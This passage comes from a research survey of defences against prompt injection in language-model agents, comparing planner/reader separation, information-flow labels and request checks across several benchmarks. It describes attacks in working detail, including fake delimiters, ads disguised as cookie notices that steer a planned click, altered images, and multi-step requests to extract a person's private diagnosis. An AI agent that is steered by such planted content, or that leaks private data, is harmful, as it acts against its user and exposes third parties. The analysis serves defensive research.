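Hiding the data from the planner halved the attacks' success rate. Many of the attacks that still succeeded fooled the reader with fake delimiters, the marks that separate one field or record from the next. The reader is a language model, so it has to judge where a field ends, whereas a conventional program follows fixed rules. An attacker can write something in one field that looks like the start of another, and the reader then extracts the wrong value.

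The normal policy checks stopped few of the remaining attacks. Strict mode stopped all of them by also labelling anything that depends on a condition computed from untrusted data. This suggests that many of the attacks worked by changing a decision in the program without copying a bad value into a tool call. Foerster and colleagues describe a related attack, called branch steering, in which false observations make a fixed plan follow a harmful path it already contains.

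### Outsiders who ask for private information

Hiding text also offers little protection when the agent's job is to handle an outsider's request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who use ordinary requests to make an agent reveal someone's private information. In its main example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to learn the diagnosis.

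Emily has three ways to get Mark's diagnosis. She can create a shared page about his care and ask Jane to fill in a section, so that revealing the diagnosis looks like normal teamwork. She can list several possible diagnoses and ask Jane to delete the incorrect ones, which reveals the correct one without Jane's agent writing anything private. Or she can request the details on a separate shared page and send an email asking only for the word "completed" in reply.

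Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal, their own system based on information-flow control, with a detailed prompt that tells the agent to verify identities and get consent. They tried each approach three times in 105 scenarios, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to run the agent and another model to judge how much private information leaked. The table shows the share of private items that leaked.

| Attack | Prompt-based defence | FlowSeal |
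|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Using two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal keeps a register of private records, their owners and the people who may receive them. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something, so the check runs even if the agent fails to recognise a privacy problem. If the recipient isn't on an approved or blocked list, a separate model compares the proposed output with the private records the agent has read and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

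The result depends on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues made it always answer SAFE, leakage from the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. When they made it always answer BLOCKED, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. FlowSeal guarantees that the check runs, but not that its answer is right. The checking model sometimes misses private information that the agent has paraphrased, and it can miss information split across two messages that each look harmless.

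Shim and colleagues also tested the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. Another prompt-based defence leaked 34.7% of private items and FlowSeal leaked none, though this test counted only facts that appeared word for word in Notion. The study excluded prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether hostile text could fool the checking model. It also didn't test FIDES. They argue that their attacks would defeat FIDES because a language model enforces its policies, but in the design Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code enforces them.

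### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's stock injections have become much less useful for comparing defences. In the same study that found a 49.1% success rate for data injection, only 0.2% of 935 existing AgentDojo instruction attacks worked on the undefended agent. When nearly every attack fails without a defence, a success rate of zero with one is little evidence of how well the defence works.

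Newer tests support the finding by Nasr and colleagues that attacks adapted to the defence are harder to stop. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites injections for a particular agent and defence over a small number of attempts, using only the success or failure of each attempt as feedback. This raised the attack success rate against many defences that had looked strong in fixed tests. The rate rose sharply when the user relied on the agent to find details or actions in text an attacker could alter. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some defences with low attack success rates in fixed tests had rates as high as 50% under adaptive attacks.

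These results come largely from filters and trained models, and rewording helps an attacker much less against a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues also point out that earlier tests concentrated on attacks that add actions, which separation rules out by design. More tests of this kind can find bugs in an implementation, but they reveal little about the attacks that separation leaves possible.

When the plan already contains a call that is useful to an adaptive attacker, the attacker would look for a believable account number, a misleading review or a fake delimiter that the reader accepts. The injections in the FIDES and Randori experiments were fixed in advance and were mostly commands. Their low success rates therefore support the claim that separation prevents extra actions much more strongly than the claim that labels prevent the misuse of planned actions.

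## Can an attacker steer a plan it cannot rewrite?

An attacker who can't add an action to a plan can still look for a useful one already in it. A short email plan contains few such actions. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need much longer plans, with fallbacks for whatever might appear, so an attacker has far more actions to choose from.

### Why clicks are hard to check

A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and then looks at a new screenshot. This lets it use programs that have no special tools for agents, but it also undermines two assumptions behind the designs described so far.

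A planner can plan an email task without seeing the mailbox because it knows what the mailbox tool does. But for a task that involves clicking through a graphical interface, it can't know in advance where a button will be, whether a pop-up will cover it, or whether the browser is even open. An ordinary agent finds out by looking at the page, including anything an attacker has put there.

The other assumption is that a policy check can tell what an action does. This is easy for a call to an email tool, but for a click the check may see only a pair of coordinates. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that the same coordinates can mean different things depending on the website, its current state and the screen resolution. Rules about browser commands are also easy to get around. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to a website, it got there through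 a search engine.

### Writing every branch in advance

Foerster and colleagues showed that a planner can direct actions on a screen without seeing it. Their agent, CaMeL-NOVA, extends CaMeL's text-based design. The planner writes one program that covers all the situations it expects, and the program branches on answers from a quarantined reader that can interpret images.

1. The planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, and writes the whole program before any model looks at the screen.
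2. When the program runs, it asks the reader to describe the screen.
3. A separate model call compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
4. The controller uses this answer to choose a branch.
5. The program asks the reader for the coordinates of a button, clicks there, and checks whether the screen changed. If it didn't, the program tries a fallback.

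The planner never receives the answers. To help it plan for them, Foerster and colleagues put common routines into its standing instructions, such as closing cookie-consent pop-ups and recovering from failed clicks. The table shows the average size of the resulting plans.

| | AgentDojo tasks | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
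| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Conditional branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan never run, because they are fallbacks for situations that don't arise. Even so, the agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts using the full method, which produces these longer plans, compared with 11 of the same tasks using the basic instructions.

Those tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, 339 of which it can score automatically. Foerster and colleagues report that separation improved a small model's performance by up to 19% and kept up to 57% of a large model's. Both figures compare several attempts by the separated agent with one by the ordinary agent. The raw counts are less favourable:

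| Model operating the screen | Tasks tried | Ordinary agent, one attempt | Separated agent, one attempt | Separated agent, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |

In the second row, the separated agent tried only the 109 tasks that the ordinary agent had already solved. This favours the ordinary agent, which might not have solved all of them again. But the separated agent's small model had the much larger GPT-5 as its planner, and the agent still completed fewer tasks on the first attempt. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and a failed attempt may already have changed something.

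The baselines are also old. Foerster and colleagues limited the ordinary Claude agent to 15 steps per task, and it scored 37.7%, while its published score with 50 steps was 58.1%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 83.4% on OSWorld by September 2026. Better models may help the separated agent too. With each of three very different readers, it completed between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, so its success depended mostly on the planner.

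### How a fake button works

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a monthly forecast on a weather website. Like most plans for using the web, the program contains a routine for cookie notices:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if matches(screen, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    button = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    click(button)
```

An attacker buys an advertisement on the weather site and designs it to look like a cookie notice. The reader reports that a notice is visible, so the program enters its branch for handling cookie notices. The reader then returns the coordinates of the button in the advertisement, and the program's click opens the attacker's website. This is branch steering, because the attacker used a branch that was already in the plan.

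The advertisement only has to look convincing, and it doesn't need to give the reader any instructions. The attacker chose the outcome by controlling what the reader saw. The control flow is still intact, because every step that ran was in the planner's program and ran in the planned order, under the planned condition.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a fixed program determines that the agent will click, but not what the click will do. The planner meant to close a notice, but the agent opened a website that the plan never mentioned. For an agent that works through a screen, the guarantee against added actions therefore covers clicks and keystrokes but not the operations they trigger.

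How much harm the attacker can do depends on what else is in the plan. Foerster and colleagues consider it easy to redirect or stall the agent, because one false answer in a common routine is enough. To steal money, the attacker needs a user whose task already involves a transfer and an agent that is logged in to the bank. The attacker must then falsify at least two answers consistently, such as those about the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something private and later sends something out. Their demonstrations were among the easier attacks. One used fake cookie notices. The other used an image with subtly altered pixels on a medical website. The image made the reader choose the link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database the user wanted, and give a plausible reason for the choice.

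Two checks used additional models to review the reader's answers. The first compared the answers with the page's underlying structure, and a stronger version also compared them with the screenshot. The first caught 6 of 10 fake notices and wrongly stopped 4 of 17 legitimate tasks. The stronger version caught 5 of 10 notices in a more flexible advertising format and wrongly stopped 3 of the 17 tasks. The altered image got past both.

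### Replacing clicks with named functions

Piet and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by giving agents named functions for each website, such as searching for a product or adding it to a basket. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that an agent could do all of them with a program written in advance if every site had a complete set of functions. For 81% of the tasks, no model would have to read the page while the program ran. These figures are judgements about the tasks, not results from running an agent, and the functions often don't exist. For example, the programming interface for WebArena's forum covers only 33% of the forum's tasks.

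In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the missing functions by hand for four WebArena sites. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests a program before contacting the site. Averaged over three models, it completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent completed 66.7% with the same functions and a browser, and 55.1% with the browser alone. Planning without seeing the site can therefore improve performance when the agent has suitable functions.

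Baya also resisted all 84 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of injections on websites, while the two ordinary agents had attack success rates of 16.2% and 25.5%. Those rates count any step towards the attacker's goal. The ordinary agents reached the goal itself in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and website, where the success rate was 5.6%.

Named functions remove the fake button, but an attacker can still supply false data that determines which branch runs. Chow and colleagues say Baya does not try to prevent this. If an injected review makes the agent buy a counterfeit, the agent has still carried out a planned purchase. The masking system by Nikolić and colleagues has the same limitation, and it also depends on correctly marking the untrusted parts of each page. When a model did the marking on three real websites, it missed almost none of the element types it should have hidden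 on one site, but about a tenth on another.

### How COBRA limits each branch

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks what an agent does without replacing the screen. An agent's clicks can change something on a website only if the browser sends the site a request. Unlike a click, a request identifies an operation, such as posting a comment or adding an access key. ceLLMate checks these requests against rules, using an *agent sitemap*, a file that lists the site's requests and what each one does.

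*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with a branching plan. In its system, COBRA, each branch has its own limits on where requests may go and what they may contain. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy an item if the displayed price is at most $50.

1. The user approves the shop's sitemap, and the planner writes the program using the request and the sitemap. If the program needs a sensitive value that no trusted source provides, such as a delivery address, COBRA asks the user for it now.
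2. Ordinary code extracts the branches from the program. The planner model then writes limits for each one, covering the permitted websites, operations and field values.
3. During the run, the reader reports a price of $40. The controller takes the purchase branch and puts that price into the branch's limits.
4. The agent clicks to place the order. Before the request leaves the computer, ordinary code compares it with the limits. If the price field contains $80, COBRA blocks the order, whichever button triggered it.
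5. When the program leaves the branch, the permission to buy expires.

COBRA applies the same limits when the agent calls a tool directly instead of using the screen.

COBRA's check doesn't prove that the reader reported the true price. It works here because the order contains a price that COBRA can compare with the reader's answer. Some checkout requests contain only item numbers, so COBRA can't enforce a limit on their total. COBRA also doesn't count requests, so an agent could place a permitted order twice.

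### Results on STEER-Bench

To test COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. Some tasks are paired with several attacks, which makes 199 attack configurations in total. Only 74 of these can run on agents that lack COBRA's extra features.

| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
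| Ordinary agent | 67 of 74 (90.5%) |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |
| COBRA, with the relevant protection switched off | 174 of 199 (87.4%) |
| COBRA | 0 of 199 |

Separation alone made almost no difference to these attacks. But CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues took from OS-Harm, an older benchmark that includes injected commands. CaMeL-NOVA has no policy checks, so the comparison doesn't show how well a separated agent with good policies would do.

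STEER-Bench also includes attacks that don't target the choice of branch. Attacks that change a value in an otherwise correct request, much like the data injection described earlier, succeeded 96% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA. Attacks that try to introduce an action outside the plan succeeded 89% of the time, even though separation should prevent them. This may be due to the weakness that Piet and colleagues identified, in which a planned click triggers an unplanned operation.

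Without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance. Its checks blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs, all in groups that test how permissions change or combine across branches.

### What COBRA needs in advance

COBRA's protection is much weaker without a sitemap, because it can then only restrict which websites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 19 WASP attacks that try to send an unauthorised request. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19. Without them, it blocked the five that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. For example, an agent with permission to comment on a GitLab issue could also add a key that gives access to the code.

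Websites rarely publish these sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts one. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. Someone still has to review each draft and keep it up to date. COBRA can't limit a field that the sitemap omits. Each user also has to approve the sitemap, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how the website works.

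The limits come from a model. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote down the correct limits for 30 configurations before running COBRA, and the limits COBRA produced passed their tests in 28. One of the two failures blocked a legitimate operation, and the other allowed an unauthorised one. Ordinary code reliably enforces the limits, including any mistakes in them.

Asking the user works when the user knows the answer. In 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value, such as an address, COBRA completed 10 when the user supplied the value, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told COBRA to use the value already on file, it completed none. It stopped safely each time, but a user who has to look up every address gets much less help from the agent.

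### How strong is the zero?

The same five people built COBRA and STEER-Bench, and four of them also worked on CaMeL-NOVA. Each of STEER-Bench's nine groups of attacks targets one of COBRA's protections. This is a good way to test whether each protection has an effect, but it makes a perfect score less surprising. COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other researchers. Of those, 1,210 came from a single benchmark and involved changes to a tool call that COBRA can inspect directly. The 23 it didn't block included requests that differed only in the meaning of their text, and correct tool calls that a malicious server handled harmfully.

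Zingrillo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works and can adapt after watching it run, but their experiments used fixed attacks and tested each comparison agent once per configuration. One test does cover an attacker whose wording always works, because the researchers told an ordinary agent to obey any instructions that appeared on the screen. COBRA's request check still blocked all 21 unauthorised requests.

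Better wording can't get a forbidden request past this kind of check. An adaptive attacker would look for a harmful request that the limits allow, or a route that COBRA doesn't inspect, such as a desktop email program that sends messages without web requests. The experiments didn't include a search for such gaps, so the zero result is good evidence that the checks work as designed but weak evidence that the limits cover everything an attacker could use.

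### Tasks completed with COBRA

Zingrillo and colleagues also measured ordinary performance on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds tools the agent can call directly. Each agent had up to five attempts per task.

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

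The improvement in the first row coincides with adding a much stronger model. When the same model did both jobs, COBRA completed a quarter to two fifths fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, completed spreadsheet tasks fell from 35 of 47 to 14, although completed code editor tasks rose from 14 of 23 to 18.

Merging several plans into one reduces the need for repeated attempts. To do this, the planner writes five programs using different strategies and combines them before the run. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

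All these runs used the weaker protection, which restricts only the websites an agent may contact. The utility test of the stronger checks was much smaller, covering 11 web tasks that COBRA had already completed with the weaker protection. COBRA completed 10 of them with automatically drafted sitemaps.

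## How many tasks does the separation cost?

COBRA's lower completion rates don't show why it failed each task. A separated agent can fail because its planner mishandles values it can't see, or because a policy check blocks a step the user wanted. Even when it succeeds, it usually makes more model calls than an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive. A better model may make fewer planning mistakes, but the policy check will still block any call that the rules forbid.

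### Which tasks require the planner to look

The Project X request is *data independent*, because the same sequence of calls works whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues define *S*(*d*) as the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the user's data is in state *d*. The task is data independent if the sets *S*(*d*) for all possible states have at least one sequence in common. For the definition to cover tasks like this one, an argument passed as a variable has to count as the same argument whatever text it stands for.

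In a *data-dependent* task, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. For example, one AgentDojo user asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and book a room if the hotel's rating is above 4. The planner can't decide whether to include the booking until it knows whether the rating is above 4.

Costa and colleagues sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. Within the data-independent tasks, they separated those that only move data around from those in which a model has to read some of it.

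| Share of tasks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent, no reader needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data independent, reader needed | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

A planner that receives no information about hidden text should therefore complete nearly all the workspace tasks but only slightly more than half of the banking and Slack tasks.

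Some tasks require less reading than the request suggests. In one Slack example, the user asked for Alice to be added to the channel with the fewest messages. The planner fetched each channel's messages and could see how many there were, but not their text. One channel had no messages, so the planner passed that channel's name, also hidden, to the tool that adds members.

### Planning with hidden values

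Comparing FIDES, with its policy checks off, to a basic agent shows how many tasks are lost by hiding text. Costa and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o and with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The averages weight each environment equally.

| Agent and model, checks off | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
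| FIDES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Basic, o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, o1 | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 77.6% |

Hiding text reduced the share of tasks completed by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o but only about 6 with o1. GPT-4o could question the reader and use its answers, but it did so inconsistently and sometimes confused variable names. The basic agent did about equally well with both models, so o1's advantage was specific to working with variables.

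Some of GPT-4o's successes were also lucky guesses. All the travel tasks require some reading, so the variable-passing agent, which can't question the reader, should complete none of them. But it scored 43% with GPT-4o, in some cases by recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1 it scored 2%, probably because o1 guessed less. A planner can therefore get a higher utility score by guessing at information it doesn't have.

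With newer models, the separation causes a similar, fairly modest drop in completed tasks. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the FIDES approach to web browsing. Its agent, also called SPIDES, hides the untrusted or private parts of a page from its planner, which can question a reader about them or reveal them. The evaluation covered 56 tasks across 28 simulated websites. When an action would break a policy, SPIDES asks the user for approval, and in these runs a simulated user approved every request. The results therefore mostly measure how hard it is to work with hidden values.

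| Model | Data independent, ordinary agent | Data independent, SPIDES | Data dependent, ordinary agent | Data dependent, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.3% | 81.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.9% | 69.8% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% | 92.0% |

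With the first three models, SPIDES lost 7 to 14 points on the 41 data-independent tasks. With the two Opus models, the provider's safety filters sometimes blocked the ordinary agent when it read attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding the attachments from the planner, so it gained tasks for reasons unrelated to planning.

The high scores on the 15 data-dependent tasks warrant some caution. Zverev and colleagues ran all of them with what they call a negative fixture, presumably data that doesn't meet the condition for acting. If so, a correct run would often end without the action that is hardest to get past a policy check.

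### Legitimate steps that the policy refuses

FIDES doesn't ask the user when a call breaks a policy, so turning on its checks shows how many tasks the rules themselves block.

| Agent and model, checks off → on | Banking | Slack | Average of four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | 98.8% → 37.5% | 93.3% → 20.0% | 84.3% → 41.9% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% → 52.5% | 63.8% → 47.6% | 60.6% → 50.0% |
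| Basic, o1 | 96.2% → 37.5% | 87.6% → 17.1% | 84.0% → 44.4% |
| FIDES, o1 | 78.8% → 56.2% | 79.0% → 54.3% | 77.6% → 60.8% |

Checks reduce the basic agent's task completion most because, once it reads any untrusted text, they block most of its later actions. Hiding text therefore lets an agent complete more tasks when checks are on, although it completes fewer when they are off. With checks, FIDES completes more tasks on average than the basic agent, but still far fewer than an undefended agent.

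The travel tasks are an exception. Their policies allow many tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private information goes to the wrong person. Turning on the checks did not lower the basic agent's score, which was 73% with GPT-4o, compared with 41% for FIDES. When the rules are lenient, hiding text mainly gives the planner more chances to make mistakes.

Many of the refusals are deliberate. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Once the planner reads the file, the policy blocks the payment or update. FIDES also blocks the hotel request if the planner reads even the word "true" to learn that the rating is above 4, because the tested version had no policy that accepted untrusted booleans.

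Other systems lose a similar share of their tasks. In Girrens and Wang's tests of SPA on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, label checks reduced utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. Turning on TypeGuard's policies also cut its score on the Slack tasks by about half. SPA's checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0%, so they prevented many legitimate tasks while stopping very few of those fixed attacks. They may help more against an attacker who looks for useful calls already in the plan.

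The loss also depends on which policy the system enforces. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with a policy based on where data came from, using the same enforcement system for both. With one of AgentDojo's own defences also switched on, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the other. The higher figure is an improvement only to the extent that the two policies stop the same attacks.

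### Extra model calls, tokens and delay

A separated agent costs more to run because it uses a reader as well as a planner. Zverev and colleagues estimated that a SPIDES run cost between $0.37 and $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for the ordinary agent. They used list prices from September 2026 and ignored the discounts that providers give for repeated input. They also used the same model as planner and reader, so a cheaper reader might reduce the difference.

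The number of reader calls depends heavily on the design. SPIDES averaged between 1.3 and 2.8 calls per task. In the same tests, the masking system by Nikolić and colleagues averaged between 8.3 and 33.8, and used the most tokens with three of the five models. The masking system's reader can return only short typed values, while SPIDES can store a whole passage of free text in a variable and pass it on unread.

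Delays can be much longer than these costs suggest. *AttriGuard* (2026) timed several defences on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. CaMeL and another isolating design, IPI-Guard, took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as the undefended agent. A user might accept that delay for an overnight task but not for a quick question about a calendar.

Some of the overhead comes from unoptimised research software. FIDES sends the reader one question at a time and runs one tool at a time. Costa and colleagues suggest grouping the questions and running independent tool calls in parallel, which would reduce the number of turns.

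### CaMeL and Randori in 2026

Garby and colleagues more recently compared agents on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times per agent and model. Each percentage in the table therefore comes from 48 runs without an attack. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | Not tested |
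| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | Not tested |
| Randori, checks always on | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 75.0% ± 20.0 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 62.5% ± 24.2 |

CaMeL completed about half as many tasks with its checks on as with them off. Randori, the agent written in the LLMbda language, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off. The intervals are wide because there are only 16 different tasks. With GPT-5.2, the interval runs from about 11% to 64% for CaMeL with checks and from 56% to 94% for Randori. Both agents tried the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise than comparing these two intervals.

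The gap is clearer in the runs under attack. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed the task in 65.0% ± 6.7 of them, and CaMeL with checks did so in 30.0% ± 8.1. But only 233 of CaMeL's 432 runs finished. The narrower margins also count each pairing of a task with an attack as a separate sample, although all the pairings use the same 16 tasks.

### What endorsement contributes

Garby and colleagues attribute part of Randori's advantage to endorsement. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. Written in the style of the earlier CaMeL example, the plan might be:

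```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_reader("Find the account number to pay", bill)
amount  = ask_reader("Find the amount due", bill)
send_money(to=endorse(account), amount=endorse(amount))
```

The `endorse` line lets the payment go ahead by removing the file's untrusted label from the account number, which the payment tool would otherwise reject. The planner writes this line before anything reads the file, so text in the file can't cause it to add an endorsement. An endorsement inside a block of code has no effect if untrusted data determines whether that code runs.

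The planner has no evidence that the account number is genuine. It endorses the number because the user asked it to pay whatever bill is in the file. Garby and colleagues describe this endorsement as a record of trust the user has delegated. An attacker who can replace the file also benefits from that trust, as happened in the two successful attacks on Randori.

When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, utility fell by 12.5 percentage points with Qwen and 10.4 with MiMo, or six and five runs out of 48. Both falls are well within the margins of error, but they have a clear explanation. Three of the 16 tasks require an action based on a file's contents, and Randori's rules make such actions impossible without endorsement. Two of those three tasks are difficult even with endorsement.

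With MiMo, the only model tested in all four configurations, endorsement explains less than half of Randori's lead over CaMeL with checks. Randori scored 27.1 points more with endorsement and 16.7 points more without it. Its looser rules probably explain much of the remaining lead. Under CaMeL's stricter rules, Randori would probably complete fewer tasks or need more endorsements. Garby and colleagues' claim that Randori achieves its security with essentially no loss of utility therefore holds only for the rules they gave it.

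They also describe two ways to restrict endorsement. The first lets the planner endorse only values from a fixed list, as in their email-category example. An account number can't come from such a list unless the payee is known beforehand, so this restriction would block the endorsements the banking tasks need most. The second bars the planner from endorsing any value derived from an earlier endorsement. None of the banking plans endorse such a value, so this restriction wouldn't prevent any tasks, but it wouldn't have stopped the two attacks either.

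### Asking the user instead

Asking the user can allow a task that the policy would otherwise block. It also gives someone a chance to notice a wrong value, since a user can inspect the actual account number before approving a payment, whereas a planner endorses a value before anyone has seen it.

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task. At that rate, a user who gave it 20 tasks a day would have to answer about 37 requests. SOPGuard, a browser defence that requires approval only when data moves from one website to another, needed 0.22 per task. But in a test that let the attacker choose the output of any model that had read hostile text, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

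Hiding text reduces the number of approval requests needed for a given level of protection. Zverev and colleagues compared the systems again after adding enough approval requests to give each one the same guarantees as SPIDES. With at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks with every model than either SOPGuard or the masking system by Nikolić and colleagues.

All these figures assume an ideal user who approves every legitimate request and recognises every unsafe one. Real users may tire of approval requests, and Costa and colleagues warn that these requests can also help attackers deceive the user. Neither study measured how real people respond. A tired user who approves everything would get the same utility score as an ideal user, but would also approve the attacker's requests.

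### Finer labels and separate agents

More precise labels can prevent some refusals without requiring trust in more data. A shopping page may contain the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card number. If the whole page has one label, a single review makes the prices untrusted as well. SPIDES labels each part separately, so the planner can read the prices while the reviews stay hidden.

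The website's operator has to supply these labels, because a browser can't distinguish the shop's text from a customer's. Zverev and colleagues labelled the test websites they built, but operators of real websites would have to keep the labels correct as pages change. If a label is missing, SPIDES may treat a customer's review as trusted, because that is its default for unlabelled text on websites the user has approved.

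A planner also needs access to the labels to make full use of them. In one workspace task, the user asks for a password reset link from their mailbox. FIDES failed because its planner couldn't distinguish emails from trusted senders from the rest. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner with access to the labels could consider only links from trusted addresses, and might infer the right domain from the request.

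Splitting the work between several agents is another way to stop one untrusted value from blocking unrelated actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different ways of dividing tools between agents and found that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the lost utility. The analysis used an abstract model of such systems and ran no language models, so it doesn't account for mistakes the agents might make when handing work to each other.

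### Do better models reduce the cost?

The FIDES results suggest that better models reduce planning failures much more than policy refusals. When o1 replaced GPT-4o, the average loss from hiding text fell from about 24 points to 6, but the additional loss from turning on the checks rose from about 11 points to 17. The second loss probably rose because o1 could plan more of the tasks that the policy forbids, so there were more successful plans to block.

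With checks on, FIDES using o1 completed 56.2% of banking tasks and 54.3% of Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that a perfect planner limited to data-independent tasks would complete 56.2% and 57.1%. FIDES was at or near that limit in both, although some of its successes may have been data-dependent tasks that it completed without looking at the data. It had more room to improve in the workspace and travel environments, where it completed 64.5% and 68% of tasks against limits of 95% and 90%.

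The results on banking tasks support the same conclusion. The basic agent with checks scored 37.5%, equivalent to six of the 16 tasks, with both GPT-4o and o1. CaMeL with checks got the same score with both GPT-5.2 and MiMo. With so few tasks, the agreement may be partly chance, but we would expect it if the rules, more than the models, determined which tasks were possible.

Better planning can avoid some refusals. A planner can use a channel name that the user gave instead of fetching an untrusted list, or write a condition into a program so that the interpreter tests the hidden value. It can also ask for a yes-or-no answer where the policy accepts one. But if the user wants to pay a bill whose account number appears only in an untrusted file, even a perfect planner needs a rule, an endorsement or a person's approval to use that number.

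## Can information still leak between the separated stages?

Rules, endorsements and approvals control which values an agent passes to its tools, but an outsider can still learn things by watching the agent. For example, whether it replies to an email may depend on something private, even if the reply contains nothing private.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from passing on the private data it works with. Blocking its files and messages isn't enough, because it can also signal through things not designed for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson called these paths covert channels. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) examines the same problem in AI agents, which have to send messages to be useful and could hide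 data in any of them. Metere uses "covert channel" only for data hidden in a message's content and "side channel" for signals in the timing, size, number or order of messages, although the broader sense of "covert channel" covers both.

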